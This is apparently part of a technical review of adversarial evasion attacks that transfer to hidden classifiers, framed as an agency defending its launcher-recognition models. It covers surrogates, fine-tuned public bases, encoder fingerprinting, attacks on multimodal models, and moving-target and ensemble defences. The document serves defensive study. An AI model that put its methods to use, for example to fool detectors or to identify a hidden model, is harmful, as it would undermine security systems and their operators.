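The attacks generally reduced the hardened targets' accuracy by fewer points, so much of the harm may instead come from those targets' lower clean accuracy. Hardening the surrogates may also have contributed, since Fenaux and colleagues found that hardened surrogates produce more effective attacks on hardened targets than ordinary surrogates do. The result is a good reason to test a hardened model against surrogates with other categories, but not to give up hardening.

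Uncertainty about the agency's categories may deter an adversary who has only one chance, but Richards and colleagues largely removed this uncertainty with a modified attack. At each step, the attack ignores a random selection of the surrogate's categories and averages the results over many such selections, so the finished alteration doesn't depend on any one category. On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, the number of shared categories then made almost no difference to the attack's success, which rose steadily with the amount of shared data. A single run on part of ImageNet showed the same general trend.

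The adversary can use this to estimate its chances before attacking. It can split its own pictures into two halves with few categories in common, train a surrogate on one and a pretend target on the other, and measure how well the modified attack transfers. Richards and colleagues call the result a reliable lower bound on success against the real target, based on the pattern in their experiments. They have not proved it, but an adversary might well act on it.

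### Separate samples and different distributions

The bound relies on an assumption that often fails for intelligence agencies. Suppose an agency splits two million satellite pictures at random and gives half to the adversary. The two sides then have no picture in common, but both halves are samples from the same distribution, with the same mix of vehicles, terrain, camera angles and weather. Models trained on them will learn nearly the same patterns, and differences due to chance will shrink as the collections grow.

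Suppose the agency's pictures come from a radar satellite over northern forests, while the adversary has colour photographs from a parade ground. These are different distributions, so the two sides' models would learn different things even if each side collected a hundred times as many pictures.

Richards and colleagues always split a single collection, so even their 0% setting used only separate samples from the same source. An adversary that calculates the lower bound from its own pictures is also splitting a single collection, and the bound may be far too high if the agency's pictures look different.

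An agency's most closely held data usually come from a different distribution than the data an adversary can get, because they are private on account of the sensor that collected them or the places it observed. But exclusive ownership alone doesn't make data different. If an agency bought the only copy of a large archive of ordinary commercial satellite photographs, the adversary could buy similar photographs from another company and train a good surrogate on them.

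Sah and Ghasemzadeh tested both situations in 2020, using classifiers that recognise activities such as walking and sitting from motion sensor data. In one experiment, they split each dataset's participants into two groups, then trained the surrogate on data from one group and the target on data from the other. Attacks meant only to cause an error transferred well, but targeted attacks, which are meant to produce a particular wrong answer, failed.

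They then trained the surrogate and the target on entirely different collections. In the first pair, the surrogate was trained on data from phones worn at the waist in a laboratory, and the target on data from sensors worn by people exercising outside a laboratory. With sensor readings scaled from −1 to 1 and changes of up to 0.1, the best attack deceived the target 0.19% of the time. With changes of up to 0.9, nearly half of the range, the best attack still reached only 40.23%, and no targeted attack succeeded at any size. The second pair was more vulnerable. Its surrogate was trained on data from daily life and its target on the laboratory phone data. The best attack deceived the target 25.28% of the time with small changes and 82.52% with the largest, and the best targeted attack reached 11.51%.

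These results suggest that data from a different distribution can protect a model very well against small alterations, but the amount of protection is hard to predict. The collections differed in several ways, including the people, devices and lists of activities, so it isn't clear which difference mattered most.

Another of Sah and Ghasemzadeh's experiments suggests that an agency can't estimate its protection by checking how badly public models perform on its private data. A model trained on wrist readings labelled only 18.69% of chest readings correctly. Yet the most successful attacks built on the wrist model deceived the chest model more than 90% of the time, and attacks aimed at the label "sitting" succeeded up to 80% of the time. A chest model did about as badly on ankle readings (12.20% correct), but in that case attacks rarely transferred.

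### Private categories

An adversary that wants a launcher to pass for a lorry may be able to use a surrogate that has no category for lorries. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, found that a related category can be enough. They grouped ImageNet photographs into 30 broad categories, trained surrogates on 15 of them and trained targets on the other 15. To make a target report a large vehicle, they altered pictures until the surrogates' internal layers responded roughly as they do to a small vehicle. They changed no pixel by more than 16 steps out of 255.

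This worked 65.3% of the time, averaged over targets with six different architectures. All the pictures were ones that the target had originally labelled correctly. The choice of related category made a big difference:

| Answer the adversary wanted | Related category in the surrogate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two groups of dog breeds | Spaniels | 69.2% |
| Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 65.3% |
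| Large vehicle | Boat | 2.1% |
| Large vehicle (harder test) | Train | 44.8% |
| Fungus (harder test) | Fruit | 5.6% |

In the harder test, the surrogate's categories had less in common with the target's. Attacks meant to produce the answer "snake" succeeded 84% of the time when they started from pictures of monkeys and 32% when they started from pictures of clothing. An older method, designed to change the surrogate's final answer instead of its internal layers, used the "small vehicle" category and got a target to report a large vehicle only 6.2% of the time.

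This was not quite the no-box setting, because the researchers learned which categories were related by running ordinary pictures through a target and noting its answers. But they found that most of the relationships were intuitive and stayed much the same when the target's architecture changed, and they thought an attentive attacker might guess them. The launcher's owner, for example, hardly needs a query to guess that the agency has some category for lorries. An adversary could also train a stand-in for the target and look for relationships there.

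The models shared no categories, but all the photographs came from ImageNet and so were of the same general kind. Inkawhich and colleagues also attacked models trained on Places365, a separate collection of photographs of scenes. By imitating ImageNet's mountain tents, they made these models classify pictures as campsites 59.5% of the time. Across twenty such attacks, some using categories found in both collections, the targets mislabelled at least 75% of the pictures, though often not as the researchers intended.

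Attacks built with one image collection have since become better at fooling models trained on another. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2019) showed that attacks built against a chest X-ray model misled ImageNet classifiers much more often than random noise did. *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (2022) used ImageNet alone to attack classifiers for other subjects, by disrupting low-level features of the pictures. *NAT* (2025) compared these methods with a newer one on classifiers for specialised subjects such as birds and aircraft. The classifiers' average accuracy was 70.7% under the 2019 attack, 50.9% under the 2022 attack and 40.9% under the new one.

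Forcing a particular answer is still difficult. *Towards Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) used an ImageNet surrogate against a house-number classifier and got the intended digit 19.26% of the time. Random guessing among the ten digits would produce it about 10% of the time.

### Radar, hyperspectral images and intercepted signals

Private training data gives an agency the least protection when its model analyzes ordinary photographs, because everyone has so many of them. Radar images are much scarcer. Synthetic aperture radar sends radio pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and builds a picture from the echoes. Vehicles appear as clusters of bright spots whose pattern depends on their shape and the viewing angle, so a surrogate trained on photographs would learn few of the relevant patterns.

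However, the launcher's owner may not need real radar images, because it can simulate them. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* that an adversary knows the structure of its own vehicles. The adversary can learn the satellite's viewing angle from its orbit, and get the radar's frequency and resolution from intelligence and from the signals it receives.

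They tested this idea on public US Air Force data, which pair measured and simulated images of ten kinds of military vehicle. They trained eleven target models on the measured images and surrogates on the simulated ones. Then they refined one surrogate without using any measured images, mainly by making its gradients steadier when they added noise to a picture. The figures are the average share of measured images that the targets mislabelled, with changes of up to 16 steps out of 255:

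| Attack | Surrogate trained on measured images | Surrogate trained on simulated images | Refined surrogate, simulated images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 51.87% | 24.97% | 47.36% |
| Stronger | 78.67% | 42.50% | 56.23% |

In the basic attack, keeping the agency's images private halved the adversary's success, but the adversary recovered most of that loss by refining its surrogate. The stronger attack gave a more encouraging result for the agency, as the refined surrogate still did 22 points worse than one trained on measured images. The real gap may be wider, because the surrogate trained on measured images did not get the same refinement.

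In other ways, the experiment made things too easy for the adversary. Every simulated image matched a measured one of the same vehicle from the same angle, and both sides had the same ten categories. Transfer got worse when the researchers trained the surrogates and targets on random 70% portions of their data, which no longer matched. The researchers also tested the targets on images from their training data, so the results might differ on new images. In a smaller test, closer to something an adversary could build, the researchers simulated three extra radar reflectors in each scene. The refined surrogate achieved 35.25%, compared with 26.25% for the original.

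Peng and colleagues also found that a surrogate can do the agency's task poorly and still produce effective attacks, much as in the experiment with wrist and chest sensors. Training on noisy images raised a surrogate's accuracy on measured images from 66% to 91%, but attacks built on it transferred less well. Attacks built on the refined surrogate transferred best, though it was only 47% accurate on measured images.

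Radar studies from 2025 and 2026 tested how well attacks transfer between different kinds of model, which is a separate question from how much private data protects. *SAIPAS* (2025) simulated metal reflectors around a vehicle and found that some architectures made much better surrogates than others. Reflector layouts designed on one small network deceived another network 76.9% of the time. *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026) tested attacks on nine models that classify raw radar signals. Attacks designed for photographs had "notable limitations" against these models, and one designed around how a radar receiver works transferred better. Some of an unusual sensor's protection may therefore come from a shortage of suitable attacks, and that protection would shrink as researchers develop them.

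The same may happen with hyperspectral images, which record a scene in many narrow wavelength bands and can help distinguish paint from leaves. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability for Hyperspectral Image Classification Using 3D Structure-invariant Transformation* (2025) proposes an attack designed for such images.

The data collected from intercepted radio signals depends on where the receiver is. *Channel Effects on Surrogate Models of Adversarial Attacks against Wireless Signal Classifiers* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2020) simulated an adversary who wanted a classifier to mistake a transmission for background noise. The adversary trained a surrogate on the same transmissions, but received them at a different place, where distance and obstacles had distorted them differently. Its attacks became less successful as its receiver moved away from the transmitter while staying the same distance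 from the target. Giving the surrogate a different architecture made almost no difference, so in this case private data protected the target much better than a private architecture did.

A surrogate trained close to the transmitter worked better than one trained at the target's distance, perhaps because it received a cleaner signal. This helps an adversary that wants to hide its own transmissions, since it can put a receiver right next to its transmitter. In the simulation, the adversary also knew exactly what signal the target received, and its attacks became less successful when Kim and colleagues took this knowledge away.

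How an agency represents a signal can also affect whether an attack works. In *A Deep Ensemble-based Wireless Receiver Architecture for Mitigating Adversarial Attacks* (2021), an attack built for a classifier that reads signals as they change over time reduced that classifier's accuracy to 39.14%. A classifier that read the same signals as a set of frequencies kept 89.50% accuracy against the same attack. An adversary who knew of both options could practice against both, so this protection may not last.

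Text is probably closer to photographs than to radar. Most of the language in an agency's secret collection of captured documents also appears in public documents, so a public model will have learned many of the same patterns. Private documents should help more when a classifier has to recognise something that rarely appears in public, such as one army's abbreviations or code words. However, if the adversary is the army that wrote the documents, it has plenty of them to train on.

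## What remains exposed when a public model is fine-tuned in secret

An agency with a few hundred labelled pictures of launchers will struggle to train a good image model from scratch. It is easier to fine-tune a public model in secret. But the adversary can still download the original, called the base model, which resembles the fine-tuned one more closely than any surrogate the adversary could train.

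### What fine-tuning changes

Most adapted classifiers have two parts. An encoder *f* turns an image *x* into a list of numbers that describes it, and a much smaller head *h* turns the list into a label, so the model's answer is *h*(*f*(*x*)). In the cheapest kind of fine-tuning, the agency freezes the encoder and trains only a new head. Suppose the adversary alters a picture of a launcher until the public encoder describes it exactly as it describes some picture of a lorry:

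*f*(launcher + δ) = *f*(lorry).

If *f*(launcher + δ) = *f*(lorry), then *h*(*f*(launcher + δ)) = *h*(*f*(lorry)) for every possible head *h*, because no head can use a difference that the encoder *f* has erased. The adversary therefore doesn't need to know the head, the classified pictures or the label set. In practice the match is only approximate, and some heads will react to the remaining difference.

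Full fine-tuning can change every weight, but the weights usually don't move far, because training starts from the base model's values and most of what the base has learned about edges, textures and shapes is useful for the new task too. According to *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* (2019), the encoder stays close to the original even when developers retrain the whole network on new data. Intermediate methods such as LoRA freeze the original weights and train small additions to them.

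Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Pretrain to Pain*, work out how fine-tuning misdirects an attack built on the base. Leaving aside the final loss, the base's gradient is a product of one factor per layer, *A*₁*A*₂…*A*ₘ. Fine-tuning adds a term *E* to each factor, so the target's gradient is (*A*₁ + *E*₁)(*A*₂ + *E*₂)…(*A*ₘ + *E*ₘ). If no *E* is larger than a fraction *r* of its *A*, the two products differ by at most

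(1 + *r*)ᵐ − 1

times the product of the layers' sizes. For 12 layers and *r* = 1%, that is about 13%, so the adversary's directions are probably still good. For *r* = 10% it is 214%, and the bound no longer guarantees that the two gradients have anything in common. Only experiments can show where real fine-tuned models fall.

### How much image models inherit

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream Transfer Attack*, started with three public vision transformers, each pretrained on ImageNet by a different method. They fine-tuned each one for ten tasks, including recognising cars, birds, aircraft and house numbers. Then they altered the test images using only the base model, changing no pixel by more than 10 steps out of 255. The figures are the share of all test images that the fine-tuned model got wrong, including those it would have got wrong anyway:

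| Type of fine-tuning | Average over all bases and tasks | House numbers, base pretrained with DINO |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 93.11% | 37.09% |
| LoRA | 95.22% | 78.00% |
| AdaptFormer (small added modules) | 95.32% | 90.28% |

On average, retraining every weight made almost no difference. The right-hand column is the most encouraging result for an agency. House numbers look little like most ImageNet photographs, so full fine-tuning may have changed that encoder a good deal. But the fully fine-tuned versions of the other two bases still got 84% and 90% of the altered house numbers wrong, so an unusual task doesn't protect a model on its own. A photographic model that an agency fine-tunes on radar images might resemble either case. In practice, the error rates would probably be somewhat lower, because Zheng and colleagues tuned the attack's settings and reported the best results, which the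 launcher's owner couldn't do without feedback.

An agency may want more than one label per picture, such as an outline around each vehicle or a written description. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *As Firm As Their Foundations*, tested more than 20 models for such tasks, all built on CLIP, a public model that learned to match pictures with captions. Their attack made CLIP's description of every patch of a picture as unlike the original as possible, with a limit of 8 steps per pixel. They ran it on two versions of CLIP's encoder, a transformer called ViT-B/16 and a convolutional network called ConvNeXt-L. The scores below use a different scale for each task, so they are comparable only within a row:

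| Target and task | Target's encoder | No attack | Attack from ViT-B/16 | Attack from ConvNeXt-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAN, outlining objects | ViT-B | 54.07 | 6.13 | 30.81 |
| FC-CLIP, outlining objects | ConvNeXt-L | 56.99 | 24.80 | 0.93 |
| ZegFormer, outlining objects | ViT-B | 41.27 | 9.05 | 7.64 |
| Detic, locating objects | ViT-B/16 | 51.10 | 20.12 | 15.37 |
| LLaVA, writing captions | ViT-L/14 | 106.9 | 57.0 | 84.7 |
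| LLaVA, answering questions | ViT-L/14 | 54.1 | 37.6 | 50.2 |

Question-answering was affected least. The two models tested kept 67% of their normal accuracy on average, perhaps because the answer can partly be guessed from the wording of the question. Object detectors were affected most on categories missing from their training data, where the best attack left them with 14% of their normal score, compared with 29% on familiar categories. This is a problem for an agency that hopes to find a new type of launcher before it has pictures to train on, since its model would depend almost entirely on what it learned from the public model.

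Video models built on a public encoder did no better. Lu and colleagues attacked four models that find actions in long videos. Three used a frozen encoder, and their scores fell from about 50 to below 1. The fourth used a fine-tuned encoder, and its score fell from 53.17 to 3.05. A basic older attack had left the fine-tuned model at 21.08 and the other three at 7 or 8. Fine-tuning therefore gave real protection against the older attack, but most of that protection disappeared when the attack improved. In *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025) added image retrieval and depth estimation to the list of affected tasks.

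These attacks try to cause any error. That is enough for the launcher's owner if the agency's only labels are "launcher" and "no launcher". With forty labels, the model might just label the disguised launcher as another type of launcher, which an analyst would still examine. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) uses a stricter standard, under which an attack built on a public encoder succeeds only if the unseen model gives the label the adversary chose.

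### Text classifiers and their parents

The evidence on text is harder to interpret. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*, studied ten pairs of models from the sharing site Hugging Face, each a parent and a child fine-tuned from it. They used six attack methods on 400 texts from four collections of English reviews. On average, 78.57% of the samples that defeated the parent also defeated the child, though the paper's introduction gives 71.3%. Ordinary samples succeeded 58.24% of the time, so knowing the parent's weak spots raised the success rate by about 20 percentage points.

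Qin and colleagues don't make clear whether they showed the child the same altered text or attacked it afresh from the same original. A fresh attack would need query access to the child, and the result would mean only that some texts are easy to attack on both models. Some of the successes against two of the children may also be ordinary mistakes by those models, because neither was built to judge an English film review. One detects harassment in Spanish tweets, and the other sorts financial text by environmental and social topics. In these two pairs, the child appeared more vulnerable than its parent by over 30 and over 35 points, the largest increases in the study.

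Overall, the children were more vulnerable than their parents in all eight pairs that used the BERT architecture and less vulnerable in both pairs that used Electra. Two pairs are too few to justify choosing Electra. The study suggests that a parent's weak spots help predict its child's, but an agency shouldn't read 78.57% as the chance that a rehearsed document would deceive its own classifier. For large language models, *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that weaknesses discovered in a base model carry over best to its own fine-tuned versions.

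### Hiding which base the agency used

All this assumes that the adversary knows which base model the agency used. The agency could keep that secret, but it has few plausible choices. Among 45,688 text classifiers on Hugging Face, Qin and colleagues found only 455 that had served as a starting point for others, and the ten most popular accounted for 31% of the reuse. The launcher's owner could test each disguise on several popular bases.

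An attack may also work well when the adversary guesses the wrong architecture. In Hu and colleagues' tests, attacks made with the wrong encoder did more damage than attacks made with the matching one against ZegFormer, one other outlining model and all five detectors built on ViT-B/16. The wrong encoder, ConvNeXt-L, may have done more damage because it is the larger network. For other targets, the right guess mattered a great deal. FC-CLIP scored 24.80 when attacked with the wrong encoder and 0.93 when attacked with its own. However, both encoders belonged to the CLIP family. Encoders with the same architecture that had been trained only to classify pictures made much weaker surrogates. An agency therefore has more reason to hide what kind of pretraining its base model had than which version of CLIP it picked.

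An adversary with even brief query access to a fine-tuned model can often identify the public model underneath. In *Pre-trained Encoder Inference*, Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024) built 18 image classifiers from six public encoders, which they kept frozen. For each candidate encoder, they made images that looked nothing like a chosen photograph but that the encoder would represent in the same way. If the hidden classifier gave these images the photograph's label unusually often, the candidate was probably its encoder. This method identified the right encoder in 16 of the 18 cases and named none in the other two. When the researchers left the right encoder off the list of candidates, the method wrongly picked another in one case out of six.

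The preparation cost about $100 per candidate, and by the study's settings, the hidden classifier had to label only about 310 images. Related candidates are harder, but not impossible, to tell apart. *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (2021) tried to distinguish public models from tampered versions fine-tuned from them. It correctly traced 19 of 27 classifiers built on the tampered versions and 15 of 27 built on the clean ones.

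An adversary that knows the base can also make a better copy of the target. Fu and colleagues collected a hidden CIFAR-10 classifier's outputs for 50,000 images and used them to train imitations. The imitation built on the correct encoder agreed with the target on 98.16% of test images, compared with 73.69% for one built on a wrong encoder and 19.38% for one trained from scratch. In the no-box setting the adversary can do none of this, so the base stays secret longer unless a contract notice or a supplier reveals it.

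Hiding the base model may protect better against a chosen wrong answer than against errors in general. Fu and colleagues' method works only because an image made to imitate a photograph for one encoder usually fails to imitate it for another. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, images made with the right encoder got the intended label 52% of the time, compared with 2% or less for images made with the wrong ones. But these images started as random noise, and the method had to estimate gradients from queries. With full access to five encoders, Jia and colleagues steered commercial models whose encoders they didn't know.

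### Retraining more, or replacing the encoder

The agency can also try to make its model less like the base. *Reusing Deep Neural Network Models through Model Re-engineering* (2023) attributes inherited defects to developers reusing all the base's weights, including those irrelevant to the new task. Removing the irrelevant weights first reduced inherited defects and kept accuracy comparable. This seems a sensible precaution for a launcher classifier, which doesn't need weights that only help distinguish dog breeds, although the weights it does need will still carry weaknesses.

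Training for longer, or changing the weights more, should also help, as the right-hand column of Zheng and colleagues' results suggests. But the agency chose a public base because it had too few labelled pictures, and training this heavily on a few hundred of them could destroy the general knowledge it wanted from the base.

Replacing the encoder is the most thorough remedy. It may be more practical than it sounds, because an encoder can learn from unlabelled images, and an agency with its own satellites has plenty. The adversary would then have no copy of the model the target was built from and would have to rely on ordinary surrogates, but the agency would have paid for most of a custom model.

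### Hardening the base or the fine-tuned model

Starting from a hardened base makes the attack much less effective. When Zheng and colleagues repeated their attack on models fine-tuned from such a base, the error rate stayed below 30% after full fine-tuning and below 45% after LoRA. Clean accuracy was similar, but LoRA left the model almost 10 points more vulnerable. An agency that uses a hardened base therefore has a reason to pay for full fine-tuning, which is hard to justify with an ordinary base.

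The agency can also harden the model during fine-tuning by training it on adversarial examples built against the base. This resembles PubDef, except that the agency knows which surrogate the adversary is most likely to use. Zheng and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10 with two kinds of attack. One, called PAP, adds the same pattern to every picture, and the other is their own, which tailors the alteration to each picture. For the base pretrained with AugReg, the results were:

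| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PAP | Accuracy under tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAP | 97.69% | 97.89% | 26.25% |
| Tailored | 90.5% | 90.52% | 87.75% |

A developer who tested the first model only against PAP would have thought it nearly perfect. The second model is much safer, but its accuracy on ordinary images is 7 percentage points lower. The size of that drop depends on the base model. With one pretrained using a method called MAE, both kinds of training gave accuracy above 96% on ordinary images and above 94% under the tailored attack.

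Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, try to avoid any loss of clean accuracy. They report that an earlier defence, Gen-AF, raised accuracy under attack from 35.58% to 62.28% but cut clean accuracy from 81.99% to 68.69%. Their own defence, ZePAD, combines two public encoders that the defender hardens with a third that the defender trains privately on unaltered local images. Each encoder has its own head, and more confident heads get more weight in the final answer. In a direct comparison with Gen-AF, ZePAD reached 73.26% accuracy under attack and 82.07% on clean images.

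In the harder test of ZePAD, the adversary had both public encoders but not the private one. Average accuracy under attack across six image collections ranged from 52% to 89%, compared with 14% to 41% without the defence. In a separate experiment, Lei and colleagues removed one part at a time. Removing the private encoder lowered clean accuracy from 91.66% to 84.51%, but lowered accuracy under attack only from 74.71% to 72.47%. Removing the hardening lowered accuracy under attack to 59.40%. The hardening therefore provided most of the protection, while the private encoder mainly preserved clean accuracy.

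The results are promising, but they come from small networks, and "zero sacrifice" is too strong because clean accuracy fell slightly in several tests. The main attack on ZePAD also used a single pattern for every picture, the kind of attack against which Zheng and colleagues' weaker defence appeared effective. An agency should test ZePAD against a tailored attack before relying on it, and should allow for an adversary that trains its own substitute for the private encoder.

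### A public base or a vendor's

Some vendors fine-tune their models for customers without releasing the base model's weights. The adversary then can't calculate gradients on the base model, though it may be able to buy access. Fu and colleagues needed only the candidate encoder's outputs, which some companies sell, and used about 20,000 queries, costing $2, for each image. The images were only 64 pixels square, and the method requires the encoder's raw output, a list of numbers. A vendor that sells only finished answers reveals less, so before adapting an encoder, an agency should ask whether any other customer can buy its raw output.

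No study has directly compared public and private base models, but Lu and colleagues provide a rough indication. They altered videos using SigLIP, a public encoder, and measured how often correct answers about the action shown became wrong. The rate was 76.06% for LLaVA-NeXT, an open model built on SigLIP. It was 48.8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 33.3% for GPT-5 mini, even though the limit on pixel changes was twice as high for those two. The models differ in many other ways, and newer attacks on still images have done better against later commercial models, so the gap may have little to do with whether the base is private.

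A vendor-held base also makes the agency rely on the vendor to protect part of its secret. If an adversary obtains a stolen copy, it gains the same starting point that a public base would have given it. Testing is harder too, because the agency can run the adversary's most obvious attack itself before deployment with a public base, but with a vendor's base it needs the vendor to share the weights or agree to run the test.

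## Changing, randomising and combining models

An agency can change models over time, keep several in use, or produce many versions of one design. People often confuse four ways of using more than one model, although each denies the adversary something different.

Model rotation means replacing the deployed model with a different one at intervals, so that whatever the adversary has learned about the old model becomes less useful. With random selection, the system picks one of several models for each input, so the adversary cannot be certain which model will examine a given image. In an ensemble, several models examine the same image, which can force the adversary to deceive many of them at once. A key is a secret number that changes how a model processes its input. Without the key, even an adversary who knows the rest of the design cannot build an exact surrogate.

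All four work only if the models make different mistakes.

### Retiring models after a number of queries

*Morphence-2.0* (Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete, 2022) describes a system that combines a pool of models with regular replacement. The system makes ten copies of an accurate base model and adds random noise to each copy's weights. It then retrains each copy on the original training images, shifted or rotated in a different way, and hardens some of the copies. A detector sends images that look unusual to the hardened copies and all others to the remaining copies, and the most confident copy in the group gives the answer. After 1,000 queries, the system replaces the whole pool with a new one prepared in advance.

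To test the rotation, Amich and colleagues attacked the first pool by querying it, then tried the successful images on the next four pools. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, about 87% of those images failed on the later pools, compared with only about 21% on CIFAR-10.

Neither figure is very precise. In the main MNIST test, this attack made the system err on only about 2% of images, so the 87% is probably based on a small number of successes. The CIFAR-10 figure seems to include images that the models would have mislabelled anyway. The system got about 17% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images wrong and 30% of attacked ones, so perhaps half of the "successes" were ordinary mistakes, which a closely related model would tend to make too.

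Still, Amich and colleagues admit that many of the same adversarial examples usually deceive models made from the same base. In their tests on CIFAR-10 with unhardened copies, a simple attack that deceived one copy also deceived another 95% of the time when all the copies were retrained on the same images. Shifting and rotating the images differently for each copy reduced this only to 86%. An agency that retrains its launcher classifier every month from the same public base and the same pictures therefore changes very little for an adversary.

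Rotation works much better against very small alterations. One of the attacks was designed to find the smallest change that would deceive the base model. A pool of four unhardened copies labelled about 91% of the resulting MNIST images correctly, while the base model got them all wrong. Against a cruder attack, which changes every pixel by the full amount allowed, the same kind of pool labelled only 18% correctly, compared with 10% for the base model. An alteration that barely deceives one model often fails against another, but a launcher crew has no reason to limit itself to the smallest disguise that works.

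### Voting among new models

Song, Yan and Tan (2019), in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, designed a system for products such as cars that recognise road signs. Anyone can buy a car and extract the manufacturer's model from it, so each car makes 20 new models while its computer is idle. It makes them by adding noise to the manufacturer's model and retraining, which took about 45 minutes for road signs on a small onboard computer. All 20 models classify each sign, and the system uses the most common answer. If the models disagree, the system can ask the driver.

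The design follows Kerckhoffs's principle. Song and colleagues assume that the adversary has the manufacturer's model, the training data and a full description of the method, but not the random numbers the car used. They call the new models "quasi-secret" because the adversary knows what they came from.

Images that always deceived the original model deceived a single new model of the same architecture 7% of the time on digits and German road signs, and 17% on CIFAR-10. When 20 retrained models voted, they correctly labelled up to 98% of the altered CIFAR-10 images and road signs.

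These results look far better than those of Gupta and colleagues, whose altered images worked about as well on unseen networks of the same architecture as on the networks they were made to deceive. The main reason is probably that Song and colleagues used the smallest alterations that would deceive the original model. When they allowed larger ones on CIFAR-10, more of the images deceived the new model. They also designed every attack using only the original model. An adversary that knew the method could make its own 20 descendants of that model and look for an alteration that deceived them all. Song and colleagues raise much the same objection to an earlier system, which chose among three to six models that the attacker knew.

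Models trained from scratch resisted the attacks better than retrained copies, with nearly perfect results on digits, where the copies had done worst. But training from scratch took up to four times as long, and an agency with few labelled pictures may not be able to do it.

Disagreement among the models is a useful warning, but it also causes false alarms. At the strictest setting, more than 20% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images were flagged. For road signs, a looser setting reduced false alarms to 4%, and the system resisted nearly every attack when a person settled the doubtful cases. A driver might accept that rate, but an agency that examined a million image tiles a day would have 40,000 to check.

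### Changing what the sensor measures

More recent work suggests that changing the data can be more effective than changing the weights. Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025), in *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, simulated an adversary who feeds a power grid's operators false readings, altered so that a neural network won't detect them. A pool of ten related networks, six of them hardened, caught 94.2% of the attacks by majority vote. Several fixed defences caught none, but their attackers knew the exact network in use, while the pool's attackers knew only its base model.

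Chen and colleagues then also made slight adjustments to the electrical properties of some power lines, which altered the relationship between readings in different places, and retrained the networks to match. Detection rose above 99% with only one hardened network in the pool, and the cost of running the grid rose by 0.1%. The physical adjustment without the networks detected 9% of attacks in the smallest simulated grid.

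An agency can't adjust the adversary's launcher, but it can change how it observes the launcher, for example by photographing the site from another angle or following a photograph with a radar pass. Models that learn from different measurements have to use different patterns, while models that learn from the same photographs may use the same ones. The gain would probably be smaller than in the grid, because the adversary there had built its attacks on exact knowledge of the old settings, and the launcher's owner has no such knowledge to lose.

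### Training models to make different mistakes

Some researchers train the members of an ensemble to differ, instead of relying on random noise. *DVERGE* (2020) builds on Ilyas and colleagues' explanation of transfer. It makes images that contain the fragile patterns one model relies on, then trains the other models to label those images correctly, so they learn not to use the same patterns.

*TRS* (2021) instead penalises two models when their gradients point the same way, which lowers the cosine in Demontis and colleagues' formula. It also penalises large gradients near each image, to make the models smoother. Without this second penalty, two gradients could point in different directions at the original image but line up again a short distance away.

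Both methods make the members of an ensemble differ from one another, but not necessarily from the adversary's surrogates. To make them differ from the surrogates too, an agency would have to include popular public models in the comparison, much as PubDef does in its hardening.

### A comparison of four systems

Most of these results come from the people who designed the systems. Rashid and Such (2023), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, tested their own system, StratDef, and three by other researchers. Those three included DeepMTD, which works much like the system for cars, and the first version of Morphence. The task was to detect malware in two collections of Android programs and one of Windows programs.

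The attackers trained four surrogates of different kinds, including a neural network and a decision tree, and kept only the altered programs that deceived at least three of them. The same tactic would suit the launcher's owner. The success rates below are the share of the kept programs that also deceived the target, so they exclude the programs the attackers discarded.

In the test closest to the no-box setting, the attackers had the target's training data but did not query the target. On one Android collection, at least 55% of their programs deceived each of the four systems. On the other, the rate was mostly above 80%. The Windows programs were harder to disguise because the attackers could add features but not remove them. On these programs, Morphence resisted well and StratDef stopped every attempt, but the weaker systems failed more than 95% of the time.

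Some of the systems rarely changed models. MTDeep was supposed to choose among several, but its calculations selected the same one every time. DeepMTD makes new models only when it is idle. In a separate test, Rashid and Such took programs that had deceived a system once and submitted each one 100 times. The programs deceived DeepMTD, MTDeep and Morphence every time. StratDef, which chooses among more varied models, was less predictable. Programs that had deceived it once did so again between 53% and 95% of the time, depending on the collection.

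Rashid and Such recommend combining different families of model, as StratDef does. They also advise against letting users' queries trigger a change of models. They submitted the same program to Morphence thousands of times, watched for the answer to change, and worked out that Morphence replaced its pool of models after at most about 1,000 queries. An attacker who knew this could finish an attack before the next replacement. An agency that changes its models on a calendar schedule avoids this problem.

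### Choosing a model at random

The argument for choosing models at random is that an adversary can't prepare for a model without knowing which one it will face. *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (Yang, 2018) gives the example of spammers who guess which features a filter uses and avoid them. Adding randomness when both training and using a standard method made it more robust on spam and network-intrusion data.

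Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, point out that an attacker who can keep trying benefits from the randomness. Suppose that a system picks a new model for every input, and that a malicious file deceives 10% of the models. One attempt succeeds with probability 10%, but the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is

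1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

If the system had picked one model at random and kept it, the attacker's chance of success would have stayed at 10% however often they resubmitted the file. Lucas and colleagues call the advantage gained by resubmitting the "Nag Factor", after children who ask for something until their parents give in. They confirmed the effect on a defence that adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a vote. Against repeated attempts, the defence did worse when it used new noise each time than when it reused the same noise.

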